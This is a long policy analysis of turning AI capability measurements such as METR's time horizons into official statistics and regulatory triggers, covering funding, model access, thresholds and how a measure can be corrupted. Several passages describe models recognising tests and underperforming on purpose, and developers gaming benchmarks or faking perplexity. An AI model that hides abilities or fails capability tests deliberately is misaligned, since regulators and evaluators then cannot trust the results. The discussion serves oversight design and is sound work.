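The UK code also has a temporary label, "official statistics in development", for figures that an agency is still testing with users. The label would fit a task suite such as METR's Time Horizon 2, where most of the human completion times are estimates. Officials could use the figures as an indicator while knowing that the method might change.

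### Where the comparison breaks down

Statistics agencies often have legal power to demand answers, at least for censuses and many business surveys, and they start from a list of addresses or companies. AI evaluators have no complete list of models, because developers keep some for internal use. The Labour Force Survey is the closer comparison, because households can refuse to take part. But statisticians can adjust for a missing household, because it resembles thousands of others that did answer. A frontier series depends on the most capable model, so if the company that has it refuses to take part, weighting the other companies' results cannot fill the gap.

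Unlike a loaf of bread, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or its developer may have trained it to do badly on the test. The Hawthorne effect is a mild version of this problem. The 1994 swap helped reveal that effect because the households had no reason to hide it. A model that hid an ability under both the old and new methods would pass the same check.

Official methods may also be too slow for tracking AI. Redesigning the Current Population Survey took eight years. If the UK's new survey arrives in November 2027, it will come 49 months after ONS suspended the old figures. If frontier time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double more than 13 times in that period.

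Confidentiality causes the most serious conflict with regulation. Under the UN principles, data that an agency collects about a person or company are "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". People answer surveys honestly partly because their answers can't be used against them. Under this rule, a statistics office couldn't give one developer's figures to a regulator that wanted to impose a duty on that developer. The office would also struggle to publish totals for an industry with so few companies. If only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's.

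An agency's tests of a publicly available model are less of a problem, because anyone with an account could run them. The conflict mainly affects internal models, training compute and incident records, which are the hardest for regulators to see from outside.

### Could AI measurement have an official home?

The UK already has the legal basis for an official series on AI. Its code defines official statistics as those produced by Crown bodies and certain listed organisations, so AISI's trend figures could plausibly qualify because AISI is part of a government department. The rules on release calendars and revisions would then apply, and OSR could send reviewers to examine tests that AISI keeps secret from everyone else. The main objection is that these reviewers are experts in statistics, not in cyberattacks or biology, and would need help to spot a flawed question. AISI might also have to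 delay or drop results that it could publish freely as research.

METR and Epoch AI could join OSR's voluntary scheme for organisations that don't produce official statistics but commit to the code's principles. OSR encourages these organisations to publish a statement explaining how they comply. Joining would take little effort, but a court should give it much less weight than accreditation, which requires an independent OSR assessment.

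The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, whose 40 members must produce an annual summary report. The panel's breadth could help countries agree on definitions, as the UN's statistical bodies have done for population and trade. But the panel assesses existing research and doesn't take its own measurements, and a yearly report is too infrequent to track frontier AI.

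US proposals have focused on AI's effects. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor every quarter. Compulsory reports would avoid the response problem that damaged the UK survey. However, each company would decide which layoffs AI had caused, and a company that wanted to look innovative might count more of them than one that feared bad publicity.

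An official home could give an immature measure too much authority and make it hard to change, as happened with the RPI. That risk is a good reason to start with the development label and to keep laws from depending on the figures at first. It is a weaker reason to leave the work entirely to private groups, because contracts and statutes can come to depend on a private series too, without anyone having a duty to maintain it.

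The work would probably be best split among three kinds of body. A statistics office would set the definitions, the calendar and the revisions policy, and publish industry totals. Technical bodies such as AISI would run the tests. A regulator would use its own legal powers to collect evidence for decisions about particular companies, so that nothing a developer told the statisticians in confidence could be used to penalise that developer.

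## Who pays for the series and who gives access to the models

An AI series needs more than an official host to keep going. Testing each new model takes money, staff, hard enough tasks and permission from whoever controls access. If any of these is missing when the model comes out, the series will have a gap that nobody can fill once the developer withdraws the model.

### The work behind one point

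For a model that isn't public yet, METR's staff first set up access controls and learn how the new software behaves. For an open-weight model, they have to find a host that runs it correctly and keeps no data. After elicitation, METR launches about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. Restarts, task repairs and the review for cheating extend the evaluation to at least one to two weeks.

METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership, and eight of them worked on the November capability update. The organisation also reviews companies' risk reports, investigates incidents and studies how to monitor agents. Because its capacity is limited, it can't promise complete coverage and had gaps in May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. It prioritises evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. That is reasonable for a research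 group, but a regulator would want a fixed rule for which models to test.

Early access seems to make a large difference to how soon a result appears. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it, and put it on the chart on release day, 19 November 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro the day before, and that model joined the chart 11 weeks later. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the frontier rises by half in 11 weeks. (METR was also rebuilding its task suite that winter, so access may not explain the whole delay.)

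Timing experts on long tasks adds to the bill. Suppose each task needs six attempts at $50 an hour to produce METR's usual three successes, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one:

| Human time per task | Cost per task | Cost of 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $12,000 | $360,000 |
| 160 hours | $48,000 | $1.4 million |
| 1,600 hours | $480,000 | $14.4 million |

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the cost of timing people on tasks at the limit of what models can do rises about tenfold a year, and few research budgets grow that fast.

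### Donations and free usage

METR has much more money than it did a year ago. *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) said that each of METR's three workstreams could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. By mid-August, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. It will spend the money on capabilities research, risk assessments, incident investigations and research on monitoring. At $5 million a year, the full sum would fund capabilities research alone for 14 years, but the longer tasks will raise costs.

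METR's money comes mostly from donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew and Packard foundations, and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. These rules reduce conflicts of interest but can't remove them all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports METR, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

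METR depends more on free usage, since it runs its tests partly on credits from the companies whose models it tests. According to METR (2026), attackers who stole one of its access keys in March used about $600,000 worth of models in three weeks, all on free credits from the developer. The theft gives some idea of how much such credits are worth. A developer that disliked a result could stop granting them, and METR would then have to pay for its tests or run fewer of them.

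Epoch AI relies mainly on philanthropic grants but also takes commissions from AI companies. One of these, for a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, caused a lasting dispute. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 but disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it only after OpenAI announced, on 20 December, that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

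When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 the following April, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and probably used more computing power, so the lower score isn't good evidence of cheating. The harm came from the secrecy, because readers of the December score didn't know they had a reason to question it. FrontierMath also contributes to the ECI, so an official comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's could ask for ECI scores with and without it.

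### Government money

Governments can fund a series without asking donors or developers. Published figures for the three main bodies are hard to compare, because they cover different things:

| Body | Published funding | How it gets access to models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (2025) | Voluntary agreements |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024 | Voluntary agreements |
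| EU AI Office | €9.08 million tender for outside technical help (2025) | Voluntary co-operation, and legal powers since August 2026 |

The main risk is a change of policy. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the US turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. Changes like these might end a series on bias, but probably not one on cyberattacks.

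The funders also overlap. AISI is one of METR's donors, and the EU AI Office pays METR to help assess the risk that people lose control of AI. A budget cut at AISI could therefore weaken two series. The staff overlap too, since Jean-Stanislas Denain, who helped develop the method behind Epoch AI's index, now works at METR.

### What happened to the Keeling Curve

The record of atmospheric carbon dioxide has nearly ended several times. Charles David Keeling began measuring at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii in 1958, with money from an international research programme. Budget cuts stopped the measurements there for about three months in 1964. In the 1970s the National Science Foundation came to see the work as routine monitoring, which it didn't consider its job to fund. Keeling described these struggles in a 1998 memoir, *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth*.

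Funding problems continued under Keeling's son Ralph, who appealed to the public for donations in 2013 after federal support shrank. In 2025 the White House proposed a budget that would have ended funding for the observatory itself.

The funders' objection was natural, because research agencies reward discoveries and a series gets its value from repeating the same measurements every year. METR's donors could easily come to share this view. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers the months to June, is mostly about a new kind of risk assessment. It mentions time horizons only in a list of other research, although the old task suite had by then stopped giving reliable results for the best models.

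A short gap would harm an AI series more than it harmed Keeling's carbon dioxide record. Carbon dioxide was rising by less than one part per million a year in the 1960s, so the underlying level changed by less than 0.1% during the three months missing from his record, and Keeling could estimate the missing values from the seasonal pattern. AI time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by 78% in three months.

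### From public products to legal powers

Anyone with an account can test a public product, and the developer has little chance to influence the result. But public versions often hide the model's reasoning, which reviewers can use to spot cheating, and their safeguards may block a cyber or biology task that the model could do. METR treats access to hidden reasoning, or to models without their usual safeguards, as a separate and more sensitive category.

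Access before release solves the timing problem but lets the developer set conditions. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit reports to the company for approval. METR (2026) also describes restrictions on its staff, who refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and can see what the model wrote only if they are working on the evaluation. These restrictions limit leaks but leave fewer colleagues able to check the work.

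In February and March 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared private information about how they used AI and how fast it was improving. They had no right to approve the resulting industry report, but according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could have left the project silently before it approved the use of its private information. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

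A reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for voluntary testing, and this imbalance is a particular problem for a measurement series, which exists to make comparisons. Voluntary access also produces uneven coverage. Since October 2025, METR's updates page has listed seven assessments devoted to Anthropic's models or safety work, three to OpenAI's, and none to any other developer's. The most open company may therefore get the most criticism, which would give the others a reason to stay closed.

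Legal powers can change this balance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission require access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

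Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check a provider's compliance when documents don't settle the question. Neither ground clearly covers testing every new model to keep a measurement series up to date. The law also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers internal models.

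### The October arrangement with Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team's six members have almost the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

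Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition more clearly than the dependence condition, since it uses free credits and now equipment from Anthropic. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Anthropic's models, so Accenture's independence needs at least as much scrutiny as METR's.

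Anthropic could not veto METR's two reports of 5 November, but it could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended heavily on that material. In the assessment of whether research at Anthropic had sped up, METR could publish its main conclusions, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

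That is a legitimate aim, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing. They still can't check how METR weighed that evidence, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment also took a lot of work for a single estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Repeating the assessment every quarter at five companies would take about a dozen people working almost full-time. The results would form a series only if each company allowed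 METR to publish the same kinds of figures every time.

### Unreleased models

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, as METR's main chart does. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, so the best public model is usually some months behind the best model in existence. If progress is exponential,

true frontier horizon = public frontier horizon × 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

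If developers release models six months after training them, the longest time horizon of any model is 1.8 times the longest of any public model when horizons double every seven months, and 3.2 times when they double every 3.6 months. GPT-4 had a similar lag, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

A constant lag leaves the measured growth rate unchanged, but a changing lag distorts it. Suppose true horizons double every 3.6 months for two years. In the first year developers become more cautious, and the lag grows from two months to six. In the second year they release the models they had held back, and the lag returns to two months.

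| | Progress in true frontier | Progress in public frontier | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 months | 8 months | 5.4 months |
| Second year | 12 months | 16 months | 2.7 months |

Someone who saw only the public models would conclude that the pace of progress had doubled when it hadn't changed. A developer is also most likely to hold back a model because it is unusually good at something dangerous, so a chart of public models' dangerous capabilities would leave out the models that mattered most.

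METR may know that its chart is out of date but be unable to say so, because under its confidentiality policy staff should not use non-public information when commenting on developers. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to something counts as a possible accidental disclosure, because others could work out by elimination what it does have.

How much this gap matters depends on the danger. Public models are the right ones to measure for misuse by the public, but companies' most advanced internal models matter more for model theft or for AI that speeds up research inside a company. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and nothing makes their measurements comparable. Developers could also report when each model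 first went into wide internal use. Evaluators could then plot models by that date, which would correct the estimated growth rate afterwards but wouldn't give an earlier warning.

### How to keep a series going

Multi-year funding would protect a series from a cut in any one year's budget. Five funders could give equal five-year grants, with one grant ending each year, so that losing a funder would remove only a fifth of the income. A legislature could also charge developers a compulsory levy and let a public body distribute the money. Developers would still pay for the tests, but none could stop paying because of an unwelcome result. US drug companies pay similar fees towards the regulator's reviews of their products, though these give the industry some influence because Congress renews them every five years after negotiations with the companies. Evaluators also need a reserve to buy model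 usage at full price, so that a developer can't end a series by withdrawing free credits.

Keeping retired models available would make revisions such as METR's in January much easier. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preservation doesn't give evaluators a way to run them. The cost needn't be high. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running it takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 per chip-hour, renting 25 chips for one week a year would cost about $12,600. A developer could run the tests on its own machines, so the weights would never leave the company. The developer would also have to keep the software that ran the model, because new software can change the results.

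A standing access agreement would settle the terms before anyone knew the results. It could specify which internal models the evaluator may test and how soon, and list a few figures that the developer can't redact, such as the score of its best model. Delaying publication by three months would protect most commercial secrets, but the public figure would be nearly one doubling out of date at the recent pace, so a regulator should receive the result at once. If a company left the agreement or refused a test, the evaluator would publish that fact, whereas METR had to let companies leave its pilot without public notice.

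A second organisation should also be ready to take over. The Keeling Curve has had a second set of measurements since 1974, when the US agency NOAA began its own at Mauna Loa alongside Keeling's, and the two records agree closely. METR has taken a step towards this by releasing Hawk, its software for running evaluations, which at least one government unit now uses. A successor would also need the private tasks, the human completion times, the old results and its own agreements with developers. Both organisations could test the same three or four models every year to check whether their results match before anyone has to rely on the successor.

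## Turning a series into a regulatory trigger

Even a series with secure funding and access can't trigger a legal duty until the law defines the measurement precisely enough for a company, an evaluator and a judge to agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold. The drafters have to specify the quantity, the version of the method used to measure it, the threshold, what counts as crossing it, what happens next, and who may change the rule.

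The US standard for ozone in outdoor air is a good model for a regulatory trigger. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limit at 0.070 parts per million in 2015, and the regulation specifies the statistic to compare with it. Officials take each day's highest eight-hour average, find the fourth-highest of these values in each year, and average the yearly figures over three years. The regulation also specifies how to handle extra digits. Without that rule, two officials could reach opposite verdicts from the same readings. If the three yearly figures are 0.073, 0.068 and 0.071, their average is 0.0707, which ordinary rounding would turn into 0.071, a violation. Under the regulation, officials drop the extra digit instead, so the result is 0.070 and the area complies.

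| Part | Ozone standard | A possible time-horizon trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Daily maximum eight-hour average | 50% time horizon on a named set of software tasks |
| Method | Approved instruments and a published calculation | A numbered version of the task suite and analysis code |
| Threshold | 0.070 parts per million | 40 hours |
| Rule for crossing | Fourth-highest day of each year, averaged over three years | The published estimate, or a stated end of its interval, for any one model |
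| Consequence | EPA declares the area in breach, and the state generally has to plan a clean-up | An outside security review within 30 days |
| Revision | EPA, which must review the standard every five years | The regulator, every six months, with independent advice |

The ozone rules also cover missing data. Incomplete readings can establish a violation, but an area can't use them to prove that it complies. An AI rule needs a similar provision, because METR publishes a time horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. That is sensible for a research group, but it could leave the most capable models without a reading. The law could count any model too capable for the test to measure as above the threshold.

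Other features of the ozone standard would work badly for AI. The standard uses each year's fourth-highest daily reading so that freak weather doesn't decide the result, but an AI rule should catch a single exceptionally capable model. A three-year average would be useless for a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months, because the quantity would grow about a thousandfold over the three years.

An exact threshold doesn't help if the quantity it applies to is vaguely defined. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise their plans if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figure for work led by Claude was 26% in August, but it includes tasks that people supervised. Whether Anthropic was halfway to the trigger depends on what "substantially automate" means.

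### Hard triggers, presumptions and indicators

The same threshold can have very different legal effects:

| Design | What happens when a model crosses | Who must produce further evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard trigger | The duty applies | Nobody | The law enforces measurement errors |
| Rebuttable presumption | The duty applies unless the developer shows that it shouldn't | The developer | A rich company can contest every case |
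| Indicator | Officials must open a review | The regulator | Officials can delay or do nothing |

A presumption suits AI because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. But a developer challenging the presumption would naturally submit only the tests that favour its case. The law could require it to hand over every relevant test it has run, and keep the duty in force while the regulator considers the challenge.

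If a trigger is based on a badly chosen quantity, changing its legal form won't fix it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss those models whether it was a hard trigger or a presumption.

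### Acting on an uncertain estimate

Suppose a law requires stronger protection against theft for models with a time horizon of 40 hours, and the best model's estimated horizon is 16 hours. Reaching 40 hours takes 1.32 doublings, which is 4.8 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and 9.3 months if they double every seven months.

The estimate of 16 hours could itself be wrong. Suppose its 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is narrower than METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. It still covers 2.7 doublings, or 9.7 months of growth at the faster rate. If later models have intervals of the same proportions, the date of the trigger depends heavily on which number has to reach 40 hours:

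| Number that must reach 40 hours | Estimated horizon at that point | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval | 12 hours | 1.7 months ago | 3.2 months ago |
| Estimate | 40 hours | In 4.8 months | In 9.3 months |
| Lower end of the interval | 75 hours | In 8.0 months | In 15.6 months |

Waiting for the lower end makes a false alarm very unlikely, but if the estimates are accurate, models will reach a horizon of 75 hours before the duty begins. Acting on the upper end makes late action very unlikely, but it would impose the duty on models whose horizon is probably nearer 12 hours.

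The right choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and D the cost of delay when the model really has crossed. Acting is worthwhile when

probability that the model has crossed > F / (F + D)

If acting too early and acting too late are equally harmful, the regulator should act at a probability of 50%, which is roughly when the estimate reaches 40 hours. If acting too late is nine times as harmful, it should act at 10%. Assuming that the upper half of the interval follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability reaches 10% when the estimate is about 18 hours. At the faster rate, the best model's estimate would reach that level in less than three weeks.

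Anthropic has already, in effect, acted on the upper end of its uncertainty. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for needing them, though it hadn't confirmed this.

### Earlier thresholds for slower procedures

A trigger also has to allow for the time between the measurement and the protection. If that takes T months and horizons double every d months,

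trigger level = horizon at which protection is needed × 2^(−T/d)

For protection that has to be in place at 40 hours, this gives:

| Time needed | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 hours | 30 hours |
| 6 months | 13 hours | 22 hours |
| 18 months | 1 hour 15 minutes | 6 hours 44 minutes |

The time needed includes testing, publication, any appeal and the company's preparations. It also includes the months when a developer uses a model internally before outsiders can test it.

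It is risky to assume slow growth. If a regulator with a six-month procedure chose the 22-hour trigger and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, horizons would be about 70 hours long by the time the protection was ready.

At the recent pace, an 18-month procedure is too slow, because it would need a trigger of 1 hour 15 minutes, which OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly. A legislature can deal with this delay by passing the duty in advance and having the trigger set only its start date.

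### Capability thresholds in codes and company frameworks

Most capability thresholds in use today are described in words rather than numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can test for this by asking novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and comparing their success rates. The company still has to decide how large an increase in the success rate would cross the threshold.

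The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. They must also add a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, and estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any so far. A measurement series could inform that estimate. However, the code lets each company choose its own measures and cut-offs, so tiers may not match between companies.

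Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research rely more on numbers. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set one at two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined its highest level partly as achieving a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Requiring a sustained pace guards against a lucky result, but at five times the 2024 pace, waiting three months for confirmation would allow 15 months' worth of 2024 progress. OpenAI also included an earlier sign, an AI agent better than human research scientists, but this is harder to measure.

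Anthropic's newest rule sets an exact waiting period but is vague about which models it covers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making future models more capable. The wait applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), but the quoted passage gives no test for deciding which models do. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index can be too close to distinguish, so it could be impossible to tell whether a new model had advanced the frontier.

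Häggström's main objection is that 14 days is far too short. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He argues, however, that even a limited wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by 9% in 14 days and by 46 to 77% in 60 to 90 days. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so Anthropic's wait could end before an outside result arrives.

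### Should developers limit pretraining loss?

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss in November as part of a proposal for common limits. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity (lower is better) until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. The restriction would therefore depend on two measurements, perplexity to trigger it and progress in understanding and monitoring to lift it.

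In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan welcomes shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it is available earlier than most capability tests. That matters because a trigger based on public models would miss stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

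Kaplan is more doubtful about loss as the basis for a limit. Two of the objections, as Lorica summarises them, are that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. There is good evidence that companies could use reinforcement learning to get around a limit. A limit at GPT-4o's loss would have allowed the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which was 22 capability points at about the same loss, or about 19 months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

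Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raised similar concerns about OpenAI's plan in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, before Kaplan's reply appeared. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn of an overhang, a store of better methods that companies discover but don't use while the limit holds. If a company then broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump.

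They also show how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could cheat less obviously by making its model give almost no chance to one token in every thousand. If that raised the loss on those tokens from 1 to 50, the average loss would rise by 0.049. That would hide almost four months of OpenAI's progress, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's estimate of the recent trend.

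Even so, Larsen and colleagues would support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and would prefer to combine it with restrictions on new training methods. One METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much development work AI does and how well people can monitor it. Perplexity looks useful as one early indicator among several, but too easy to get around as the only trigger.

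### How a consequence corrupts a measure

People have more reason to distort a number once money or a legal duty depends on it. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by using a different kind of measurement, taken with portable instruments while the cars were being driven.

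METR's chart was open to distortion even when only prestige was at stake. In December 2025, the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the topics of METR's 14 tasks lasting one to four hours were public. A developer could train on similar work, perhaps without meaning to affect the chart. If a model went from passing seven of the 14 tasks to ten, its log-odds of success would rise by 0.92. At METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, that would multiply the model's time horizon by 2.9 if those tasks alone determined it. METR's fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, so the real effect would be smaller.

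A legal trigger would give developers an incentive to seek low scores instead of high ones. Keeping some tasks private works well against inflated scores, because a model trained on the public tasks will do worse on the private ones. It works less well against deliberate failure, because a model that recognises a test can fail the private tasks too. METR's notes for November describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model trained to underperform could use similar clues to recognise capability tests.

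Several different kinds of series are harder to fake at once than a single one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its computing power. If a model scored badly on a test while the company's researchers relied on it for difficult work, the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

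Combining series can also reduce honest mistakes. Suppose each of four series gives a false alarm 20% of the time and detects a real crossing 80% of the time, with independent errors:

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen series crosses | 20% | 80% |
| Any of the four crosses | 59% | 99.8% |
| At least two of the four cross | 18% | 97% |

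The two-out-of-four rule does better than a single series on both counts. The advantage is smaller when the series share errors, as two indices built from the same benchmarks would, so a regulator should choose series based on different evidence.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors look for cheating directly by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) examines how to audit companies' reports of what they use their chips for. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have a strong reason to cheat, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. A regulator would need to see all the evidence, including the kind that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

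### The case against automatic triggers

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that" depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role. The problem is worst for the most capable models. A company that wants to show its model is safe needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but a test on which the model scores near the maximum gives only a lower bound. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, considers using unsolved research problems instead. These are much harder to exhaust, but a model's failure to prove a theorem would be weak evidence about whether it could break into a power station.

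An automatic rule can also miss changes in risk unrelated to capability, such as a developer removing safeguards or publishing a model's weights. People may treat a model just below the threshold as safe. A threshold written into law can also make it hard to adopt a better measurement method, as happened with Britain's Retail Prices Index.

These are strong reasons not to halt a training run because of a single time horizon. They are much weaker reasons to oppose an automatic duty to notify the regulator, retest a model or give auditors access, because a false alarm would waste a few weeks of work. Leaving everything to judgement is also risky, since the people deciding will be under commercial and political pressure. Amodei recommended a wait of at least 60 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14.

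A law could start the process automatically but leave the final decision to officials. Crossing the threshold would trigger a retest within 30 days, using private tasks and at least one different kind of measure. The regulator would then have another 30 days to impose a duty or explain publicly why none was needed. If it did neither, a temporary duty would apply until it decided, so a company would gain nothing by delaying the decision.
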